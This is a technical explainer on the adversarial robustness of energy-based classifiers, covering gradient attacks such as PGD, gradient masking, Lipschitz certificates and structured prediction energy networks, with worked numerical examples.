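# Adversarial robustness of classifiers that decide by minimising a learned energy

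## How an energy-based classifier decides and how it is attacked

An energy-based classifier is a machine-learning model that learns to assign a single number, called the energy, to each pairing of an input with a possible answer. By convention, a low energy means a good fit, so the classifier returns the answer with the lowest energy. For a photograph of a truck, a well-trained model gives the pair (photograph, "truck") a lower energy than the pair (photograph, "car"). If there are too many possible answers to list, the system searches for the lowest energy by gradient descent. It starts from a guess and repeatedly changes it in the direction that lowers the energy fastest.

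Many kinds of neural classifier fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly to cause an error. Attackers usually find these inputs by following gradients, as the classifier does to find its answer. The classifier holds the input fixed and adjusts the answer to lower the energy, while the attacker adjusts the input until a wrong answer has the lowest energy. Both therefore need useful gradients from the same learned function, and it is not obvious which benefits more when gradient descent on that function is easy.

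### Energy, decision and probability

LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, gave the standard formulation. For an input x and an answer y the model computes E(x, y), and the decision is

y* = argmin E(x, y), taken over all allowed y.

One of their examples is an image with six possible answers: human figure, animal, airplane, car, truck, or none of these. The model computes an energy for each answer and picks the answer with the lowest. Training lowers the energy of the correct answer and raises the energies of wrong answers, especially the one whose energy is currently lowest. The energy gap is the difference between the lowest and second-lowest class energies for one input, and an attacker has to close it to change the model's answer.

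Energies become probabilities through the Gibbs distribution, a formula from statistical physics:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(−E(x, y)) over all answers.

A model that assigns an energy to inputs alone gives p(x) proportional to exp(−E(x)) in the same way. Z(x) is often impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer, so the decision does not need it. Dai and Du (2026) observe in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the argmin rule works even for an energy that defines no valid probability, provided a minimum exists. Energies also have no natural unit. Multiplying all of them by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged but pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which matters a good deal for measuring robustness.

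Any ordinary neural classifier fits this description. Such a network computes one number per class, the logit f_y(x), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Setting E(x, y) = −f_y(x) gives exactly the Gibbs formula. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, went one step further and derived an energy for the input alone from the same logits:

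E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_y(x)), summed over the classes y.

Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes E(x) but not the class probabilities. Ordinary classifier training therefore does not constrain E(x), whereas training the joint energy-based model (JEM) of Grathwohl and colleagues also fits E(x). Under the softmax reading, every standard network that a small perturbation can fool is already an energy-based classifier, so any robustness advantage of energy-based systems has to come from how they are trained or how they search.

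### What the search varies

When there are only a few labels, the classifier can compute the energy of each of the K labels and pick the lowest, which gives the exact minimum without gradient descent. An attacker can therefore treat it as an ordinary feedforward network.

Descent becomes necessary when the answer is large or continuous, such as a restored image. Dai and Du describe structured prediction energy networks, which assign many yes-or-no labels to one input at once. These networks let each label take any value between 0 and 1, run gradient descent on the whole vector of labels, and round at the end. Each step has the form

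yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − η ∇_y E(x, yₜ),

with η the step size, followed by a correction that keeps the values between 0 and 1. The energy is not convex in y, so the search finds a local minimum, and which one depends on the starting point and the number of steps.

Other systems vary their own hidden units. A Hopfield network, an early model of memory, has units with values +1 or −1, symmetric connections W and biases b. Its energy in state s is −½ sᵀWs − bᵀs, and it changes s until it settles. Others vary a latent code, a short vector z that a generator network G turns into an image. They search for the z whose image G(z) is closest to the input and classify that image instead. Finally, some systems move the input x itself towards lower energy before classifying it, to try to remove an attacker's change. This is called purification, and it often uses Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with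 random noise added at each step.

What the search varies directly affects an attacker. A search over outputs keeps the attacked input x in the energy function at every step, whereas a search over inputs only starts from x and may move away from it.

### Failures with and without an attacker

An attacker can make a classifier err by changing x, which changes the energy surface over the answers. A wrong answer may then have the lowest energy, so a search that works perfectly will return it.

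A system that decides by descent can also fail on a clean input, because its search may end in a false minimum, a wrong or meaningless answer to which the model gives low energy. Dai and Du trace part of this problem to training methods, many of which raise the energy only at points that a short search from the training data reaches. Low-energy regions far from the data therefore go largely uncorrected, and a longer search at test time can reach them.

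More computation helps with only some false minima. If the correct answer has the lowest energy but descent stops in a shallow false minimum, more restarts will help. If the false minimum has lower energy than the correct answer, a better search will find it more reliably, so accuracy falls as the optimiser improves. An attacker can exploit either case, by deepening a false minimum or by steering descent into an existing one. A system that compares a finite list of labels makes no search errors, but it can still assign the lowest energy to a wrong label.

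### An attack worked by hand

For example, a two-class model might assign an image an energy of 1.0 for the correct class and 1.4 for the wrong class, a gap of 0.4. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each by at most ε = 8/255, about 0.031. This limit is the perturbation budget, here set per pixel (L-infinity).

Write D(x) = E(x, wrong) − E(x, right). The decision is correct as long as D is positive. For a small change δ,

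D(x + δ) ≈ D(x) + ∇D(x) · δ.

The most damaging change within the budget moves every pixel by the full ε against the sign of its slope. Pixel i then lowers D by ε |∂D/∂xᵢ|, and all pixels together lower it by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute slopes. If that norm is 20, D falls by 20 × 8/255 ≈ 0.63, from 0.4 to about −0.23, and the decision flips. The probability of the correct class drops from 60% to 44%. A budget of 0.02, just over 5/255, would be enough to bring D to zero.

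A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a norm of 20 means an average slope of only 0.0065 per value. The attack works because thousands of these negligible contributions add up in the same direction.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on which norm limits the change. If the slopes are equal in size, the gradient's L2 norm (its ordinary length) is about 0.36. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can then lower D by only 0.18, which is too little to change the decision. The per-pixel attack above makes a change with an L2 norm of about 1.74. Robustness figures under different norms are therefore not directly comparable.

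All this arithmetic assumes that the slope stays roughly constant across the budget, which depends on how smooth the energy is in x.

### Projected gradient descent

The attack by hand takes a single step. The literature calls it the fast gradient sign method, and it can miss when the surface bends between x and the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single step by many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as a way to solve a maximisation problem: among all permitted changes δ, find the one with the highest loss L(x + δ, y), where the loss is usually −log p(y | x) for the correct y. The procedure is:

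1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project: set any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, then restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

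Each step computes xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y))], where Π is the projection. With α = 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel starting from its original value can reach the limit in four steps, and later steps only move the image within the permitted region.

In the two-class example, the loss is log(1 + exp(−D)) and its gradient is −p(wrong | x) ∇D. The gradient has the opposite sign to ∇D, so PGD on the loss descends the energy difference D.

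Mądry and colleagues tested how reliably PGD finds the worst case by restarting it 100,000 times around individual test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at many distinct points, but the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Their networks were ordinary feedforward ones, so the experiment does not guarantee the same clustering for a classifier with a search loop inside it. PGD has nevertheless remained the standard benchmark attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it that way.

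### Poor gradients and apparent robustness

Multiplying both energies in the two-class model by 1,000 changes neither the decision for any image nor the set of adversarial examples. But it raises D to 400, so p(wrong | x) becomes exp(−400), far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold. The computer rounds it to zero, the whole loss gradient becomes zero, and PGD makes no progress. A naive test would therefore make the classifier look robust, even though an attacker who minimises D directly, instead of using the loss, can still flip the decision within the same 8/255.

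This is gradient masking, in which a classifier appears robust because the attack's gradients are too poor to find its errors. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defenders had claimed, without proof, that all nine withstood white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and procedure. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the defenders had chosen.

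Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of obfuscated gradients, and a classifier that searches can have all three. Rounding and other non-differentiable steps shatter the gradient, leaving it wrong or non-existent. Random noise, as in Langevin dynamics, makes the gradient differ from run to run. Long chains of computation make it vanish or explode. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) attributes vanishing and exploding gradients to defences that feed the output of one network evaluation into the next, as inference by descent does.

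Suppose the system purifies an input by T steps of the form xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η ∇E(xₜ). The derivative of the result with respect to the starting image is a product of T matrices I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy at each step. In a direction where every factor is 0.9, the derivative after 100 steps is about 0.00003. This correctly reflects that small changes in that direction have almost no effect on the result, but it doesn't show whether a slightly larger change would lead the descent to a different minimum. If the search instead varies the output y, x enters each step directly through E(x, y), so every step adds its own term to the derivative and the gradient need not vanish.

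A full-gradient attack differentiates exactly through every step of the defender's search. It uses a lot of memory, and the products above may still make it useless. Athalye and colleagues therefore introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) as a substitute. The attacker runs the defence g unchanged to obtain g(x) and computes the classifier's gradient at that point. In the backward pass, the attacker treats g as the identity function. This approximation is roughly right because a purifier is meant to return nearly the same image, and the errors average out over many steps.

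PixelDefend shows the effect. This defence searches near the input for an image to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. Its developers had dismissed an attack through the whole system as impractical and claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 9%. Replacing the defence with the identity on the forward pass as well as the backward pass did not work at all, so the attacker has to run the defence.

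Attackers handle randomness in a defence with expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced to make adversarial examples survive changes of angle and viewpoint. At each step, the attacker samples the random choice several times, averages the gradients and follows the average. This is valid because the gradient of an expected value equals the expected value of the gradient. One of the ICLR defences resized and padded each image at random, and its developers had said it was computationally impossible to attack over the many possible patterns. EOT reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

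Defense-GAN replaces each image with the nearest one that a generator can produce, which it finds by descent over the latent code. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. An exact search would have returned these unchanged, but the actual search was inexact and altered them. A BPDA attack succeeded on only 45% of MNIST images, so the defence kept 55% accuracy, apparently because its optimiser was imperfect.

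Masking is likely when single-step attacks beat iterative ones, when attacks without gradient access beat white-box attacks, or when random sampling finds errors that PGD misses. An attack's success rate should also rise with its budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. The rescaled two-class model fails this last check because its zero gradient stays zero however large the budget is. Passing these checks does not rule out masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise the habit of treating them as a sufficient test, since they miss some cases of masking in defences that inject noise.

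Attacking a classifier that searches takes so much computation that testers may be tempted to run a shorter attack. If the classifier takes 100 descent steps per decision, a 100-step PGD attack needs 10,000 energy gradients for one image before any backward pass, and averaging over ten noise samples raises this to 100,000. Athalye and colleagues reject such limits on the attack, because a defence is no more robust than another just because it takes ten times as long to break at the same perturbation size.

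## What a smooth energy surface does and does not guarantee

The hand-calculated attack succeeded because the energy difference D had roughly the same slope across the whole perturbation budget. Researchers call such a function smooth, but they also cite smoothness to explain why gradient descent works and why a classifier ought to tolerate small changes. The word covers four different properties, and an energy can have some without the others.

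### Four properties with one name

Wherever the gradient ∇_y E exists and is not zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers the energy. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, have kinks where no gradient exists, though a search rarely lands exactly on one.

Bounded curvature tells the designer how large a step can be. If the gradient g = ∇_y E changes by at most β per unit of distance, a step of size η satisfies

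E(y − ηg) ≤ E(y) − η(1 − ηβ/2) ‖g‖².

The energy therefore falls at every step as long as η is below 2/β and g is not zero. With β = 20, any step size below 0.1 works. We can't tell from the inequality which minimum the search will reach.

The Lipschitz constant L of the energy with respect to the input x is its steepest slope in x, so a change of length r in x changes the energy by at most Lr. An energy that is easy to minimise over y can still be steep in x. For example, (y − sin(1000x))² has a curvature of 2 in y everywhere, so descent on y is easy, but the minimising y can move from −1 to 1 when x changes by about 0.003.

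Limiting a function's values also does not limit its slope. For example, sin(1000x) always lies between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. *NRGPT* (2025), which presents an energy-based alternative to the GPT language model, derives limits on the value of the model's energy from its normalised inputs and the largest singular value of a weight matrix. A lower limit stops descent from reducing the energy for ever.

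The fourth and oldest meaning is the assumption that a classifier will give points close to a training example that example's label. This assumption concerns decisions, and none of the three properties above implies it.

### Nearby points and linear models

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) stated the assumption about nearby points explicitly and reported that deep networks violate it. They used a numerical optimiser to find small changes to images that made a network misclassify them. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, people could not distinguish some of the altered images from the originals. The altered images still showed the same objects, so the assumption held for the true labels but failed for the labels the networks assigned.

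Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier explanations had blamed their extreme non-linearity. A linear score w · x is smooth, with a constant slope and no curvature, but an attack can still change it by shifting each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then changes by ε times the number of inputs times the average absolute weight, so if ε and the average absolute weight stay the same, the effect grows with the size of the image.

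Random noise doesn't add up this way, because most of its contributions cancel. In the two-class example, moving every pixel by 8/255 with random signs would typically change D by only about 0.011, roughly 55 times less than the attack does. A classifier can therefore handle noisy images well and still fail under attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For this model, the single-step attack is exactly the worst case. With a budget of 0.25 per pixel, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits. They concluded that models that are easy to optimise are also easy to perturb.

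One of their experiments tested the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, an energy-based generative model with several layers of hidden units. Its inference procedure is differentiable, so an attacker can follow gradients through it. The model misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST digits and 97.5% of attacked ones at the same budget of 0.25. Modelling the inputs as well as the labels was not enough to protect it.

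A shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near a stored template, misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper models with quadratic units, but every version that could resist the attack had a high error on the training set. This supports a trade-off between easy training and robustness, although only for the training methods of the time. They suggested that better optimisers might avoid this trade-off.

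*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also challenges the linear explanation. It examines the linear pieces that make up a network's output and finds more non-linearity in the direction of the single-step attack than in random directions. This contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie on one linear piece. However, many small contributions can still add up to a large change whenever most slopes keep their sign along the path, and a path can cross many pieces without the slopes changing much.

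### How far an energy gap protects the decision

A limit on the slope in x leads to a guarantee. Suppose that each class energy has Lipschitz constant L, measured in L2 distance. A change of length r can raise the energy of the correct class by at most Lr and lower the energy of any other class by at most Lr. It therefore reduces the energy gap m by at most 2Lr, and the decision cannot change as long as

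r < m / (2L).

In the two-class example, m is 0.4 and the per-pixel attack has an L2 length of 1.74, so the guarantee covers the whole budget only if L is below 0.4 / (2 × 1.74), or about 0.115. For an L2 budget of 0.5, L only needs to be below 0.4.

Converting the per-pixel budget into an L2 length can make the guarantee much weaker than necessary. An attacker limited to ε per pixel can change an energy by up to ε times the sum of its absolute slopes, so the direct condition is that this sum stays below 0.4 / (2 × 8/255), about 6.4, for each class energy. The two conditions agree when all slopes are equal. If an energy depends on a single pixel with slope 1, the L2 condition fails, even though the attacker can change that energy by only 0.031.

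Textbook versions of the bound differ by a constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states it for general p-norms. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap by √2 L, where L limits the movement of the whole vector of class scores, so an attacker cannot move two scores by the full amount at once. When L limits each score separately, the divisor is 2L.

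The gap m guarantees nothing by itself, because rescaling the energies multiplies m and L by the same factor and leaves m/(2L) unchanged. Brau and colleagues use one CIFAR-10 image to show how misleading a large gap can be. An ordinary ResNet-56, a deep image classifier, had a gap of 10.2 between its two highest scores, but an L2 change of about 0.07 closed it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which by their formula corresponds to a gap of only 0.34. That radius is still far below the L2 change of 1.74 that a budget of 8/255 allows.

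Using the bound requires a value of L. The simplest method is to multiply the constants of the layers, where a linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. Szegedy and colleagues computed such products in 2013 and pointed out that a small product rules out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove they exist, because the product is only an upper limit. Later designers therefore build the limit into the network, for example by keeping every weight matrix orthogonal so that no layer can enlarge a change to its input. They also have to train for large gaps, or the certificates will be valid but close to zero.

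Several things can still go wrong:

- Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.
- A common way of estimating the largest singular value approaches it from below. If the program stops early, L comes out too small and the certificate too large. In one demonstration a flawed program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.
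- A certificate covers stability only. If the model is wrong about x, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong nearby.

Randomised smoothing does not require knowing L. It classifies many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two leading classes receive shares p_A and p_B of the votes, the certified L2 radius is (σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)), where Ψ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.32. Brau and colleagues show that this is the same margin bound, because after the transformation Ψ⁻¹ each averaged score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original classifier. The method can therefore be used with a classifier that contains a descent loop. But the loop must run for every noisy copy, and the certificate holds only with a chosen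 level of confidence because the votes are a sample.

A bound on curvature in x can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose the gradient of D changes by at most 0.15 per unit of L2 distance. At the edge of the per-pixel budget, the linear estimate of D is then wrong by at most 0.15 × 1.74² / 2, or about 0.23. The hand-worked attack lowers D by 0.63 on the linear estimate and needs 0.4, so at or just below this curvature it is practically certain to succeed in one step. The same bound protects the image against an L2 budget of 0.5, because D can then fall by at most 0.18 from the slope and 0.02 from the curvature, half of what the attacker needs.

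### How far the answer moves

The margin bound assumes that the classifier compares a finite list of energies exactly. If the answer is continuous, neighbouring answers have almost the same energy, so there is no useful gap. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) deals with networks that label every pixel. It uses the network's Lipschitz constant L to convert an input budget ε into an output budget Lε, then finds the worst result within that output budget. This result is pessimistic because the output budget includes many changes that no permitted input can produce. Applying the method to a system that finds its output by descent raises a further problem, because L must then describe how the energy's minimiser changes with the input, not how the energy itself changes.

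Calculus gives the minimiser's sensitivity. At a minimum y*(x) the slope in y is zero, so E_y(x, y*(x)) = 0, where subscripts denote derivatives. Differentiating this equation with respect to x gives E_yx + E_yy · dy*/dx = 0, and therefore

dy*/dx = −(E_yy)⁻¹ E_yx.

The matrix E_yy is the curvature of the energy in the answer y, and E_yx measures how much the energy's slope in y changes with the input x. A simple case is E = a y²/2 − b x y, whose minimum is at y* = bx/a. With b = 1 and a = 10, an input change of 0.03 moves the answer by 0.003. With a = 0.1, the same change moves it by 0.3. The flatter surface makes the answer a hundred times more sensitive, although the slope of the energy in x is −by in both cases.

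For the minimiser to stay stable when x changes, the energy needs a lower limit on its curvature in y, whereas descent needs an upper limit to choose its step size. An energy is μ-strongly convex in y if its curvature is at least μ in every direction. If a unit change in x alters the gradient in y, E_y, by at most K, the minimiser moves by at most K/μ. Jiang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Neural Energy Elements*, give a bound of this form for a neural solver of physical problems whose input is the data on the boundary of the region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a related distinction for training between strong convexity, which keeps the minimiser from moving far, and Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much the loss varies.

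A classifier can combine this limit with a rounding threshold. Suppose the search returns y* = 0.9 and the classifier outputs "yes" above 0.5. An attacker must move y* by 0.4. If K/μ is 0.1, the input has to change by at least 4, but if K/μ is 10, a change of 0.04 may be enough.

Making the whole energy strongly convex restricts what it can represent. *MAP Image Recovery with Guarantees using Locally Convex Multi-Scale Energy (LC-MUSE) Model* (Chand and Jacob, 2025) requires strong convexity only within a distance δ of the training images. Its system reconstructs magnetic resonance scans from incomplete measurements by minimising a learned energy plus a term for the mismatch with the measurements. If μ is the strong convexity constant and σ is the noise scale in the mismatch term, a disturbance n in the measurements moves the reconstruction by at most ‖n‖/(μσ²). This bound holds only when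 ‖n‖ is at most μδσ², since a larger disturbance could push the minimum out of the convex region.

On brain scans with half the usual measurements, the locally convex energy reached an average quality of 38.34 decibels (higher is better), compared with 38.39 for an energy with no convexity constraint and 36.49 for one convex everywhere. Requiring only local convexity therefore barely reduced image quality. However, Chand and Jacob enforce local convexity through a penalty during training and estimate the relevant constant by gradient ascent, which can miss the worst case. Their experiments did not test resistance to an attacker.

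### When the answer jumps

The sensitivity formula describes one minimum as it moves. It fails when the curvature in some direction reaches zero, and it doesn't cover a switch from one minimum to another. Both happen in the energy

E(x, y) = (y² − 1)²/4 − xy.

At x = 0 the energy has two equally deep wells, at y = −1 and y = 1. The curvature at each minimum is 2 and E_yx is −1, so the formula gives a sensitivity of 0.5. But an exact search returns a value near 1 when x is 0.001 and near −1 when x is −0.001. The answer jumps by about 2 even though the energy has derivatives of every order. The margin bound does account for this jump. At x = 0.001 the wells differ in energy by about 0.002 and the slope in x is about 1, so the safe radius is only 0.001.

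A descent that always starts at y = 1 instead stays in the right-hand well as x falls below zero, even though the left-hand well is now deeper. At x ≈ −0.385, the right-hand minimum has moved to y ≈ 0.577, where its curvature is zero and the formula gives an infinite sensitivity. Below that value of x, the right-hand well disappears and the descent moves to y ≈ −1.15. The descent is more stable than the exact search because, for part of the range, it returns a local minimum that is not the global one.

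*Bifurcation Models* (2026) reports results consistent with this in learned solvers for problems with several good solutions. Some models learned by minimising an energy, and others by copying the single solution that the commercial optimiser Gurobi returned for each problem. Small perturbations barely changed the energy-trained models' outputs for most inputs, while the copying models were sensitive throughout. Stability for most inputs is weak protection against an attacker, who will look for the remaining inputs near a jump in the output.

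A guarantee against jumps doesn't require convexity. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2026) studies models of moving systems such as small drones. The model's state loses energy through friction on a learned Hopfield-type surface while an outside input pushes it. The paper takes a low-energy region around one minimum. At each point on the region's boundary, it divides the rate at which friction removes energy by the fastest rate at which an input of unit size could add it. The smallest ratio is the size of the largest push that cannot drive the state out of the region.

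In the double well, with one unit of friction and x as the push, the ratio equals the steepness of the well's wall. The region around y = 1 that extends from 0.577 to 1.291 has wall slopes of 0.385 and 0.861 at its two ends. The state cannot leave this region as long as the push stays within 0.385, the same value at which the well disappeared above. A steeper wall would hold the state against a stronger push, so a steep energy helps here. This calculation assumes that the input enters as an added force. In many classifiers x reshapes the energy in more complicated ways, which Betteti and colleagues don't cover.

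### Disturbances over many steps

Real searches take a limited number of steps, so the path matters as well as the minimum. The product of matrices I − ηH that weakens attack gradients through a purifier also describes how far apart two runs of descent end if they start a small distance d₀ apart. In one dimension, with curvatures c₁ to c_T along the path,

d_T ≈ d₀ × (1 − ηc₁) × (1 − ηc₂) × … × (1 − ηc_T).

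With a step of 0.1 and a curvature of +2, each factor is 0.8, and 50 steps shrink the disturbance to about 0.000014 of its original size. With a curvature of −2, as on a ridge between two wells, each factor is 1.2, and the disturbance grows about 9,100 times. The curvature has the same size in both cases, and each step lowers the energy. A designer therefore cannot tell from an upper limit on the size of the curvature whether the search will shrink a disturbance or magnify it. Even where the curvature is positive, the disturbance grows if the step is too large. With a step of 0.1 and a curvature of 30, each factor is −2, so the runs move apart.

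In a search over outputs, x enters every step. If an attacker changes x by a small δ, the distance between the two runs follows

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηc) dₜ − η E_yx δ.

When ηc lies between 0 and 2, repeating this step converges to −E_yx δ / c, as in the minimiser formula. Stopping early gives a smaller value. For the flat quadratic with a = 0.1 and b = 1, a step size of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.99 per step, so after 50 steps from y = 0 the sensitivity is about 4 instead of 10. The search looks more robust because it stopped early, but its answer is only 40% of the way to the minimum.

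The product of factors holds only for small disturbances. In the double well, descents that start at 0.0001 and −0.0001, on either side of x = 0, end at 1 and −1. Their distance grows 10,000 times and then stops growing, whereas a calculation with constant negative curvature would predict that it keeps growing. In several dimensions, multiplying the largest stretch of each matrix can greatly overstate the growth, because one step may shrink the direction that the previous step stretched. In Langevin dynamics, if two runs draw the same noise, it cancels from their difference and affects the factors only by changing the path. If each run draws its own noise, the two can end in different wells without any attack, so an attacker has to change how often runs end in each well.

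## Descent over outputs: structured prediction networks and energy-based transformers

A photograph or document can carry many labels at once. Twenty yes-or-no labels allow more than a million possible answers, and computing an energy for each is impractical. *Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (Belanger and McCallum, 2015) proposed searching these answers by gradient descent on an energy that a neural network learns.

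### Relaxing the labels

Their networks, known as SPENs, let each label take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. A feature network turns the input x into a vector F(x), and an energy network then gives a label vector y the energy

E(x, y) = Σ yᵢ bᵢ·F(x) + c·g(Cy).

The first term scores each label separately against the input. The second scores combinations of labels. It uses C to form weighted sums of the labels (plus constants), applies a non-linear function g, and weights the results by c. The network learns C from data, so the designer doesn't have to specify which labels exclude or imply each other. The search computes F(x) once and then computes only gradients in y.

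Suppose an image has two possible labels, "indoors" and "outdoors". The input gives them coefficients of −1.0 and −0.8 in the first term, and the second term is 4 max(0, y₁ + y₂ − 1)², which penalises choosing both. The search starts at (0.5, 0.5) with a step size of 0.1. The penalty has zero slope there, so the gradient is (−1.0, −0.8) and the first step leads to (0.6, 0.58). The labels now sum to 1.18, so the penalty adds 8 × 0.18 = 1.44 to each component of the gradient, and the second step leads back to (0.556, 0.516). The sum soon settles, but "indoors" gains 0.02 on "outdoors" at every step. After about 45 steps the search reaches (1, 0.1), which rounds to "indoors" alone. If it stopped within the first five steps, both values would still be above 0.5 and the classifier would return both labels.

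An attacker who changes x can alter only the two coefficients, because the second term does not contain x. Moving each by 0.15, to −0.85 and −0.95, makes a complete search end at about (0.11, 1), so both labels flip. The energy has no curvature in the direction that trades one label for the other, so the formula for the minimiser's sensitivity fails there. To make the classifier return both labels, the attacker would have to push both coefficients below −4 or make them almost exactly equal. The learned interaction therefore blocks most contradictory answers, but small changes to the coefficients can still produce a consistent wrong answer.

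### A second search during training

SPENs learn from a hinge loss. For an input x with correct answer ȳ, the loss is

max over y of [Δ(ȳ, y) − E(x, y) + E(x, ȳ)]₊,

where Δ counts the labels that y gets wrong and [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero. The loss reaches zero when every wrong answer has an energy above that of the correct one by at least its number of mistakes. In the example, "indoors" has an energy of −1.0 and "outdoors" has −0.8. The second answer gets two labels wrong, so its violation is 2 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 1.8, the largest of any answer. Training then lowers the energy of "indoors" and raises that of "outdoors".

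To find the worst violation, Belanger and McCallum run gradient descent on E(x, y) − Δ(ȳ, y), with a smooth substitute for Δ. If this descent stops at a weaker violation, the loss is too small and the worst answer keeps its low energy. This seems to have done little harm on a dataset with 14 labels, where a SPEN got 20.0% of the labels wrong, compared with 20.2% for a model with simpler label interactions that used exact search in training and prediction. But the two models can represent different interactions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search.

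On larger problems Belanger and McCallum measured F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model predicts. The SPEN scored 42.2 out of 100 at tagging the Bibtex collection of texts, and an ordinary feedforward network scored 38.9. On a second collection the scores were 34.4 and 33.8, and on a third the feedforward network was slightly ahead. Descent took 1.2 seconds on the 2,515 Bibtex test items, about 480 times as long as the feedforward network's 0.0025 seconds.

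### How the search finds the network's mistakes

Searching for the answer with the lowest energy favours answers whose energy the network underestimates, whereas a feedforward network is exposed only to its error at a single point. Suppose the learned energy of each answer contains an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. Among a million answers, the most negative error will typically be close to −5σ. A wrong answer with that error can have a lower energy than the correct one, even if the network is accurate on average. In practice, errors are correlated because similar answers get similar energies, but this helps descent as much as it hinders it, because a smooth dip in the energy is easier to find by following the gradient.

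Hinge training corrects only the low-energy regions that its own search reaches. Belanger and McCallum regard the others as fairly harmless because they do not affect the loss. That reasoning holds as long as prediction follows the same search paths as training, but a different starting point, a longer search or a changed input can lead to regions that training did not visit.

Their measurements also give a rough idea of whether the search or the energy causes the mistakes. On about 8% of Bibtex items, descent ended at a higher energy than that of the correct answer, so the search had failed. On the remaining 92%, it found an energy at least as low as that of the correct answer. The average F1 was 42.2, so even if every failed search scored zero, the other items averaged at most about 46. Most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from items where a better search would not help, because the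 returned answer already has an energy as low as the correct answer's or lower. Some of the loss may come from rounding, or from test items whose correct tags are incomplete.

*Input Convex Neural Networks* presents an architecture that removes shallow minima by making the energy convex in y. A suitable descent is then guaranteed to find the lowest energy, but that energy may belong to a wrong answer.

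### Training on the outputs that the search finds

In *Deep Value Networks Learn to Evaluate and Iteratively Refine Structured Outputs*, Gygli, Norouzi and Angelova (2017) train a network to predict the quality of a candidate output, such as its F1 score, then search for a good output by gradient ascent on that prediction. The negative of the predicted value serves as an energy. The training loss penalises every over- or underestimate on the outputs the network trains on, whereas a hinge loss is zero wherever the margin holds.

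The choice of training outputs matters most. Gygli and colleagues run the search during training and teach the network to predict the true value of each output the search finds. They also generate adversarial outputs by taking gradient steps that increase the network's prediction error. These steps change only the candidate output, whereas adversarial training usually changes the input.

With the same architecture as a SPEN and no pre-training, the value network scored 44.7 on Bibtex and 37.1 on the second collection, against the SPEN's 42.2 and 34.4. A separate experiment compared sources of training outputs on the task of marking the horse's pixels in small images. Training on outputs from the search plus the correct answers gave a score of 76.7%, measured as the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their union. Adding random outputs near the correct answer raised this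 to 80.8%, and adding adversarial outputs instead gave 81.6%. Most of the gain therefore comes from covering more of the output space, and targeting the network's worst errors adds a little.

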